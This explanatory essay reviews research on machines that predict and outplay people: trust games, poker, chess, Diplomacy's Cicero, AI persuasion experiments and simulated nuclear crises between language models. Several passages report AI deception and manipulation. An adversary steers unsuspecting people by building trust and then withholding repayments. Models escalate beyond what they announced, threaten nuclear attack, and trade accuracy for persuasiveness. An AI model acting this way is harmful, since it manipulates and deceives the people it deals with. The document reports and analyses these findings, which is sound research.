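In the investment task, people received 20 units in each of ten rounds and could invest any amount with a partner, played by the adversary. The researchers tripled the investment, and the adversary decided how much to return. When its goal was to earn as much as possible, it began with generous repayments to win people's trust, then cut them sharply and returned nothing in the last round. Another version, tested on 155 people, aimed to equalize both sides' total earnings, and it narrowed the gap. If someone invested 10 units, for example, it returned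 about 10 of the resulting 30, leaving each side with about 20.

Speed was useful here because the adversary needed far more practice than real people could have given it. But the practice helped only if the imitation was accurate. In the task with two squares, the researchers also trained an adversary on a standard learning algorithm instead of on data from people. Against the imitation of people, this adversary achieved 58%, compared with 76% for the one trained on that imitation.

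The better adversary's success fell from 76% to 70% against real people. They also had no reason to suspect that anyone was steering them. Choosing by coin toss would have protected them, as it does in matching pennies.

### Opponents that reason about their opponents

Marie Devaine, Guillaume Hollard and Jean Daunizeau (2014) tested people against artificial players, including some that, unlike the rock-paper-scissors programs above, modelled what the person thought about them. The simplest player learned which option a person tended to choose. A first-order player treated the person as learning about it in the same way, and chose its moves to stay ahead. A second-order player treated the person as reasoning like a first-order player.

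The researchers described the same games to participants either as hide-and-seek against another person or as gambling in a casino. People who thought they had a human opponent beat the more sophisticated artificial players, while those who thought they were gambling lost to them. Models with higher-order reasoning best explained people's choices only in the hide-and-seek version. People could apparently reason about what an opponent expected, but did so only when they thought they were playing against a person.

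This could matter outside the laboratory. For instance, a shop's pricing software might learn from customers who see only a price and don't think they have an opponent.

Harmen de Weerd, Rineke Verbrugge and Bart Verheij (2017) studied a negotiation game with no overall winner, in which both sides could gain from a trade but each wanted the better part of it. In simulations, programs gained little from first-order theory of mind but a great deal from second-order theory of mind, which let them consider what their own offers revealed about their goals. People who negotiated with these programs spontaneously used second-order reasoning when the program could use it too. The experiment suggests that a more sophisticated machine can bring out more sophisticated behaviour in people, which would reduce the machine's advantage in a contest.

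### Go and chess

The machines that beat the world's best players mostly did not estimate what their opponents were thinking. AlphaGo, a Go program from Google DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in 2016. One of its networks had learned to predict experts' moves and was right 57% of the time. AlphaGo used these predictions mainly to decide which moves were worth examining, then searched ahead and estimated who would win.

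Its successor, AlphaGo Zero (2017), showed that the human examples weren't necessary. It learned only from games against itself and won all 100 games against the version that had played Lee. A similar network that the researchers trained on human games predicted human moves better than AlphaGo Zero did but played worse.

Maia, a chess program by Reid McIlroy-Young, Ashton Anderson and other researchers (2020), tries to choose the move a person would make, including mistakes. The researchers trained nine versions, each on games between players of a different strength, from fairly weak to strong amateurs. Each version was best at predicting players near its own level, and was right about half the time. Maia-2 (2024) covers all these levels with one model and does slightly better, at a little over half.

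A typical chess position has about 30 legal moves, so predicting a player's move half the time is far better than chance, though some moves are easy to predict because they are obvious to anyone. Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, matches people's moves less often than Maia does but would beat nearly all human players. Maia plays roughly like the amateurs it learned from. Predicting a chess player's moves and beating her are different skills, because a good enough move works whatever she does next.

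Maia's predictions are more useful to a teacher than to a strong chess program. If a program can predict that players at one level usually miss a certain threat and players at the next level usually see it, the teacher knows what students should practise. Someone preparing for a match could use the predictions to look for traps that are likely to work, but a program that already plays better than every human has little need for such traps.

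### Poker

Poker looks more like a contest of minds because the players can't see each other's cards and often bluff. In 2015, four professionals played a two-player version against Claudico, a program from Carnegie Mellon University. *Artificial intelligence bot vs. the poker pros* (Los Angeles Times, 2015) quotes one of them, Bjorn Li, who said that players always try to get into people's heads but couldn't do so with a machine that "just plays according to his algorithms". The professionals still finished ahead. Another of the four, Doug Polk, judged Claudico good but not top-notch, according to Carnegie Mellon.

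Less than two years later, its successor Libratus beat four professionals over 120,000 hands. Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm had designed it to play close to equilibrium. It first worked out an approximate strategy by playing against itself, then made more precise calculations during each hand. Overnight, it improved its replies to bet sizes that the professionals had used and that its original strategy handled only roughly. It used their play to repair its own weaknesses, but didn't build a model of how each professional thought.

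A player can even bluff well without reading anyone. Suppose there is £100 in the pot and a player bets another £100. Her opponent can pay £100 to see her cards, and will win £200 if she is bluffing. If she bluffs with probability p, the opponent's average gain from paying is

$$200p - 100(1 - p) = 300p - 100$$

This is zero when p is one-third. If one in three of her bets is a bluff, the opponent does equally well on average by paying or giving up, so knowing how often she bluffs doesn't help him. Real poker is much more complicated, because the best bluffing rate depends on the cards and earlier bets, but the principle is the same.

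Equilibrium play guarantees a minimum result only in two-player zero-sum games. Pluribus, which Brown and Sandholm reported in 2019, nevertheless beat professionals at six-player poker. It too learned by playing against itself and didn't adapt to its opponents' habits. Brown and Sandholm could test its strategy in practice but couldn't prove that it guaranteed a minimum result. It probably helped that poker players aren't allowed to work together, and that several usually drop out early in a hand.

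### Diplomacy and the need for allies

A simple three-player game illustrates what goes wrong with more than two players. Each player shows heads or tails. If one player's choice differs from the other two, that player pays each of the others £1. If all three match, nobody pays. Everyone tossing a fair coin is an equilibrium, in which each player breaks even on average.

Now suppose the other two always show heads. A player who keeps to her equilibrium strategy of tossing a coin will show tails half the time and pay £2 whenever she does, so she loses £1 a round on average. If she can predict that the others will show heads, she can show heads too and lose nothing.

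It is also an equilibrium for all three players to show heads every time, or for all three to show tails every time. A machine that practised only against copies of itself might learn to show tails. It would break even while practising, then lose £2 in every round against two people who always show heads. The machine couldn't work out which convention people follow by calculating faster, because both work equally well, so it would have to learn this from people.

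Diplomacy, a board game about the great powers of Europe, has the same problem on a larger scale. Seven players negotiate in private, then reveal their moves at the same time. Promises aren't binding, but a player can rarely make much progress without another's support. In 2021, Anton Bakhtin and other researchers trained a program by self-play alone. It was better than people at a two-player version of the game. But in the seven-player version without negotiation, its style didn't fit with that of programs that had learned from human games. The researchers took this as evidence that self-play may not be enough to beat people at the full game.

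Cicero, which Meta presented in 2022, therefore learned from tens of thousands of human games. It works roughly like this:

1. It predicts what each player will do from the board and from the messages they have exchanged.
2. It looks for moves that should do well against those predictions, without straying too far from how people play.
3. It chooses its own move and a move it would like its partner to make.
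4. It writes messages that fit these plans, and discards those that look nonsensical or unwise.

When Cicero plays France and needs Germany's help against England, a move that would be excellent with that help may be disastrous if Germany attacks instead. Cicero therefore needs to predict whether the German player is likely to cooperate, and whether a message would change that. A chess player has no potential allies and can look for a move that is good against every reply.

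Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league against 82 people. Its average score was more than twice theirs, and it ranked in the top 10% of those who had played more than one game. This is the best evidence from games that predicting real people can help a machine beat them, but it doesn't show how much of the success came from prediction, because Cicero was also very good at tactics. Wichayaporn Wongkamjan and other researchers (2024) later had people play with and against it, and concluded that its strategy was stronger than its ability to persuade or deceive.

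## Persuasion, bargaining and crisis simulations

Cicero's messages mainly supported its moves on the board. Success in a debate, a sale or a negotiation depends almost entirely on words, so knowing what the other person thinks should be especially useful. An AI could pick the argument most likely to appeal to a particular voter, or ask for the highest price a particular buyer would pay.

### Debating with someone's personal details

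Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 Americans debate online for ten minutes with either GPT-4 or another participant. The researchers told each participant to argue for or against a proposition, such as that students should wear school uniforms. In half of the debates, the opponent received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. The researchers instructed GPT-4 to use these facts to make its arguments more convincing. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

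The table shows how each kind of opponent changed the odds that someone would end up agreeing more with the opponent's side, compared with an ordinary debate between two people.

| Opponent | Change in odds | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal details | +81% | +26% to +161% |
| GPT-4 without them | +22% | −16% to +77% |
| A person with personal details | −16% | −42% to +23% |

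An 81% increase in the odds means that if 40 out of 100 people would reach a certain level of agreement after debating a person, about 55 would after debating the informed GPT-4. The other two differences could be due to chance.

Part of the 81% comes from GPT-4 itself rather than from the personal details. Dividing the odds ratio with the details (1.81) by the one without them (1.22) gives about 1.49, so the details raised GPT-4's own odds of success by roughly half. That estimate comes from about 150 debates of each kind and is barely statistically significant (p = 0.04). The human debaters may have gained nothing from the details because they had no extra time to work out how to use them. Salvi and colleagues found that the details made no real difference to GPT-4's writing style, and suspect that it chose different points.

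### Personal details against other methods

A much larger study found that personalising arguments made them only slightly more persuasive. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 language models try to persuade 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. They tested three ways of personalising the arguments, all of which used the person's initial opinion and written reasons for it. Two also used nine further facts, such as age and party. Personalisation added an average of 0.43 points on a 100-point scale of agreement, and no method added more than one point in any experiment.

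| Change to the AI | Extra persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Personalising the arguments | 0.43 |
| Using ten times as much computing to train the model | 1.59 |
| Telling it to provide facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | 2.29 |
| Generating at least 12 replies and sending the one predicted to persuade best (open-source models) | 2.32 |
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.50 |

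The fourth method also relies on predicting behaviour. The researchers used 56,283 conversations to train a program that predicts how much a reply will change someone's opinion. Using it, a small model with 8 billion parameters became at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. Commercial models gained much less, about 0.6 points. Still, predicting how people in general would react to a reply helped more than knowing who was reading it, just as information about the gamble was more useful than information about the person taking it.

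The instructions that came closest to asking the models to understand the other person worked less well than simply telling them to be as persuasive as possible. These instructions asked the models to frame an issue in terms of the person's moral values, or to use "deep canvassing", in which a campaigner listens to people's experiences without judging them. The most persuasive conversations contained the most factual claims, and each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion. The methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

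The two studies may disagree partly because Salvi and colleagues had so few debates that their estimate could easily be too high. The format may also matter, because their GPT-4 wrote only one or two sentences at each stage and so had to be selective about its arguments. The newer GPT-4o made more than 25 factual claims in a conversation when told to provide information. If a voter cares mainly about hospital waiting times, one of those claims will probably be about them even if the model has no information about her, and she may also bring them up herself.

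### Debate champions and professional fundraisers

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI is more persuasive than people who are good at persuasion. They ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. The human persuaders included the winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the political issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and competed for bonuses of up to £1,000. The people being persuaded did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

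| Human persuaders | Points of persuasion, compared with a neutral chat | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary participants | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI, see how much each of their conversations had changed someone's opinion, and read what the AI would have said at any point. They made 54% more factual claims afterwards, but their improvement in persuasion was small enough to be due to chance.

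The AI's replies averaged 294 words and took under a second, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

This is good evidence that speed can give a machine an advantage over people, but the advantage came from how much it could write. The limited AI could presumably work out what its partner was thinking as well as the unlimited one, yet it only matched the debaters. In 71% of the human conversations, the persuaders said they had relied more on stories, their partner's values or open questions than on facts, but these conversations were no more persuasive than the others. The results also fit Moore and colleagues' experiment, in which o3 asked real people very little and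 persuaded them at least as well as human persuaders did.

In the final experiment, people talked with Claude Opus 4.6 or a canvasser and could then give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassing firm had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised donations by about 7p per person and the AI by about 21p. The researchers had told the AI to explain what donations achieve, so a general strategy was enough to produce this lead.

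Most of the persuasion did not last. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared after about four and a half months. The debaters couldn't paste in prepared answers. The experiments also involved strangers writing to each other, and a doctor who has known a patient for years might do much better.

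### What knowing someone's limit is worth

A negotiator usually wants to know the worst deal the other side would accept and which issues the other side cares about most, though it may prefer to hide both.

Suppose a dealer will sell a car for anything above £5,000 and makes one final offer. The buyer's limit is equally likely to be anywhere between £5,000 and £7,000. If the dealer asks for a price p, the average gain is

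$$(p - 5000) \times \frac{7000 - p}{2000}$$

The first part is the profit from a sale and the second is the chance that the buyer accepts. The best price is £6,000, which earns £1,000 half of the time. A program that could estimate the buyer's limit would help:

| What the dealer knows about the limit | Best price | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Only the range | £6,000 | £500 |
| Whether it is above or below £6,000 | £6,000 or £5,500 | £625 |
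| The exact limit | Just below the limit | Almost £1,000 |

Guessing slightly too high costs the dealer much more than guessing slightly too low. If the buyer's limit is £6,000 and the program's estimate is £100 too low, the dealer gives up £100, but if it is £100 too high, the dealer loses the sale and the whole £1,000. Real buyers can also make counter-offers or walk out because a price seems unfair, so even an exact estimate would usually be worth less than its value in the table.

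Knowing someone's priorities can make both sides better off, as prediction often does outside zero-sum games. Suppose a job candidate values working from home at £5,000 a year, and it costs the employer only £1,000. An employer who doesn't know this might offer her £2,000 more in salary instead, which costs the employer as much as it is worth to her. An employer who does know could let her work from home and cut the offered salary by £3,000. She would be as well off as with the extra £2,000, and the employer would gain £2,000 instead of losing £2,000. She could have told the employer what she wanted, but the employer might then have cut the salary in the same way.

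As in matching pennies, people can exploit a machine that acts on its predictions. If the dealer's program offers lower prices to customers who hesitate, customers will learn to hesitate. A program that ignores such signals is harder to fool but gets less information.

*A Causal Model of Theory of Mind in Conflict for Artificial Intelligence* (Gurney, 2026) sets out when a machine in a conflict should reason about the other side's mind. The main requirement is that the two sides have different information. If a dealer and a buyer both know everything relevant, including each other's limits, the dealer has nothing left to infer. Gurney also cites work by de Weerd and colleagues showing that higher-order reasoning helps in unpredictable negotiations but can do harm in simple ones, where the effort outweighs what it reveals. His practical example is a US military research programme that built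 AI coaches with a theory of mind for search and rescue teams. The teams could do the experimental tasks well without much social interaction, so the coaches' theory of mind could add little.

Gurney's model is theoretical, and the trading and investment games described earlier are only indirect evidence about bargaining. The program in the investment game never exchanged a word with its human partners. To show that a program gets a larger share by estimating each person's limit and priorities, researchers would need to have it bargain both with and without those estimates. Otherwise, it might do well simply because it can wait and keep asking for more.

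### Language models in a nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested forecasting directly by having three language models act as the leaders of rival nuclear powers. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games.

On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next action, announced what it intended to do, and then chose an action, which could differ from the one it had announced. It had 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time. The more aggressive side on each turn tended to gain territory, and a large enough lead won the game.

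Payne gave each option a number, from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, and used the numbers to score the forecasts. The models saw only descriptions of the options, not the numbers.

| Model | Average forecasting error | Forecasts within 50 points | Typical bias | Wins against other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | 66% | Almost none | 8 of 12 |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | 59% | Expected too little aggression | 6 of 12 |
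| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 | 51% | Expected too much aggression | 4 of 12 |

The better forecasters won more games, as you would expect if predicting an opponent's moves helps. But with only three models, the two rankings would match by chance one time in six. The scoring also treats some very different actions as close. A major conventional operation scores 80 and nuclear signalling scores 125, so a model that predicted the first when its opponent did the second would still count as within 50 points. The errors also don't show how much better the models did than a simple baseline, such as predicting that the opponent will repeat its last action.

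Results were very different in games with deadlines. Claude won all six of its open-ended games against other models, and GPT-5.2 lost all four of its own. In games with a deadline, Claude won two of six and GPT-5.2 won six of eight, including all three against Claude. Payne gives the same forecasting error figures for the whole tournament in one place and for the open-ended games in another, so it is unclear how much accuracy fell under deadlines. The games with deadlines also used different crises, which may explain some of the change.

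GPT-5.2's earlier restraint led its opponents to expect more restraint. In one 12-turn game, Claude was close to winning on turn 11 and thought that GPT-5.2's resolve might be weakening. It forecast a nuclear demonstration, which scores 250, but GPT-5.2 threatened a strategic nuclear attack, which scores 850, and won. In another game, Gemini predicted that GPT-5.2 would avoid nuclear weapons just before GPT-5.2 launched a nuclear campaign, which a simulated accident turned into all-out war. *Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026) describes this as "mis-predicting disastrously".

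An average error can hide this kind of failure. If a model is off by 40 points on 19 turns and by 900 on the last, which may be the turn that decides the game, its average error is 83, slightly lower than Claude's.

A model can also read its opponent accurately but fail to act on it. In one open-ended game, GPT-5.2 recognised that Claude probably saw its restraint as weakness, but stayed restrained and lost. In another, Claude repeatedly and deliberately went further than it had announced, and GPT-5.2 mistook this for a lack of self-control. Payne calls this projection, because GPT-5.2 assumed that Claude valued consistency as much as it did. In Gurney's model, too, a player bases its first guess about an opponent's sophistication on its own, then corrects the guess as it sees more.

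The models were also not very good at using words to change what their opponents did. Of 285 threats of the form "if you do this, we will do that", only 27% were followed by a less aggressive action on the opponent's next turn.

### The adversaries were also models

No person played in Payne's games, so the games can't show that a language model would outguess a human leader. The models had probably learned from much of the same writing about strategy, which could make them easier for one another to predict than people are. They also never chose any of the eight options, out of 30, that involved giving something up, from a minimal concession to surrender. Human leaders do make concessions, as the Soviet Union did in 1962 when it agreed to remove its missiles from Cuba. A forecaster that had learned only from Payne's games would have had no example of an opponent making one.

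Payne mentions a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues that compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and could not represent meaningful differences between opponents. Those models were older than the ones Payne tested, which he expects to be replaced soon as well. He also says that 21 games are too few for firm conclusions about all of his results.

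### The invasion of Ukraine

Payne's earlier trial, in which a language model predicted the invasion of Ukraine, concerned a real leader, Vladimir Putin. According to Payne's essay in Engelsberg Ideas, the model's assessment of Putin agreed with that of Fiona Hill, a leading American expert on Russia, though the model also generated an argument that she might be oversimplifying his character.

The model gave the same rating in nine out of ten attempts, which shows that it was fairly consistent, but the nine answers count as one forecast because they all concern the same invasion. Suppose a discerning model rates invasion "likely" in 80% of crises that end in one and in 10% of those that don't, while an alarmist model says "likely" every time. If you initially thought you were equally likely to have either, a correct prediction of one invasion lowers the probability that you have the discerning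 model to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 1} \approx 0.44$$

Asking about crises that ended peacefully would tell them apart. Payne also chose the question after he knew the answer. Russia had already massed troops near Ukraine in the spring of 2021, before the model's training data ended, so the model might have given the same rating without considering Putin's personality. A fair test would collect forecasts about many current crises and compare them with what happens.

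### Why real adversaries are harder

A real adversary gives a forecaster very few examples. The rock-paper-scissors programs could learn from 300 rounds, but a leader may face only three serious crises in a career. One simple way to estimate the chance that someone will do something they have done k times in n opportunities is

$$\frac{k + 1}{n + 2}$$

The formula assumes that you knew nothing beforehand and that the chance of an attack stays the same from one crisis to the next. If a leader did not attack in three crises, the formula gives a 20% chance of an attack in the next one. After 300 peaceful crises, it gives about 0.3%. But the chance may change, as it did in simulations with Claude and Gemini when GPT-5.2 faced a deadline.

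Much of the information that matters in a crisis is hidden. Payne's models could see a record of what their opponent had announced and done on recent turns. Governments, however, conceal many of their actions and often don't know what the other side has seen. Even in the simulation, a model couldn't tell whether an opponent had escalated on purpose or by accident, and 86% of the games included an accident.

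An adversary's words and actions may be meant to deceive. Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time when the stakes were low, but in the middle range of escalation it went further than it had announced 70% of the time. A program that judged Claude's honesty from the early turns would have trusted it too much later. People who know that a program is analysing their speeches and messages can also tailor them to influence its analysis.

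The adversary may also be a committee whose members disagree. In Engelsberg Ideas, Payne recalls the American debate during the Cuban missile crisis. Robert Kennedy opposed a surprise attack because it would be like Pearl Harbor, while the air force chief, Curtis LeMay, thought anything less would be like appeasing Hitler at Munich. Predicting the decision required knowing both what each man believed and whose argument would prevail.

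Sometimes even perfect knowledge of every member isn't enough. Suppose three ministers rank their options like this:

| Minister | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Negotiate | Blockade | Attack |
| Ben | Blockade | Attack | Negotiate |
| Carla | Attack | Negotiate | Blockade |

In a group of three people, a majority can prefer negotiating to a blockade, a blockade to an attack, and an attack to negotiating. If they first vote between negotiating and a blockade, negotiating wins but then loses to an attack. If they first vote between a blockade and an attack, the blockade wins but then loses to negotiating. An AI that knew all three people's preferences would still need to know the order of the votes to predict the group's decision.

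Finally, the other side can use AI too. If both governments use the same commercial model, each can put itself in the other's position, ask the model what to expect, and then do something else. Advisers can also use it to look for patterns in their own government's past decisions before an opponent finds them. Only one side had AI in the persuasion experiments, so they don't show what would happen if a voter's own assistant checked each of the 37 claims as it arrived.
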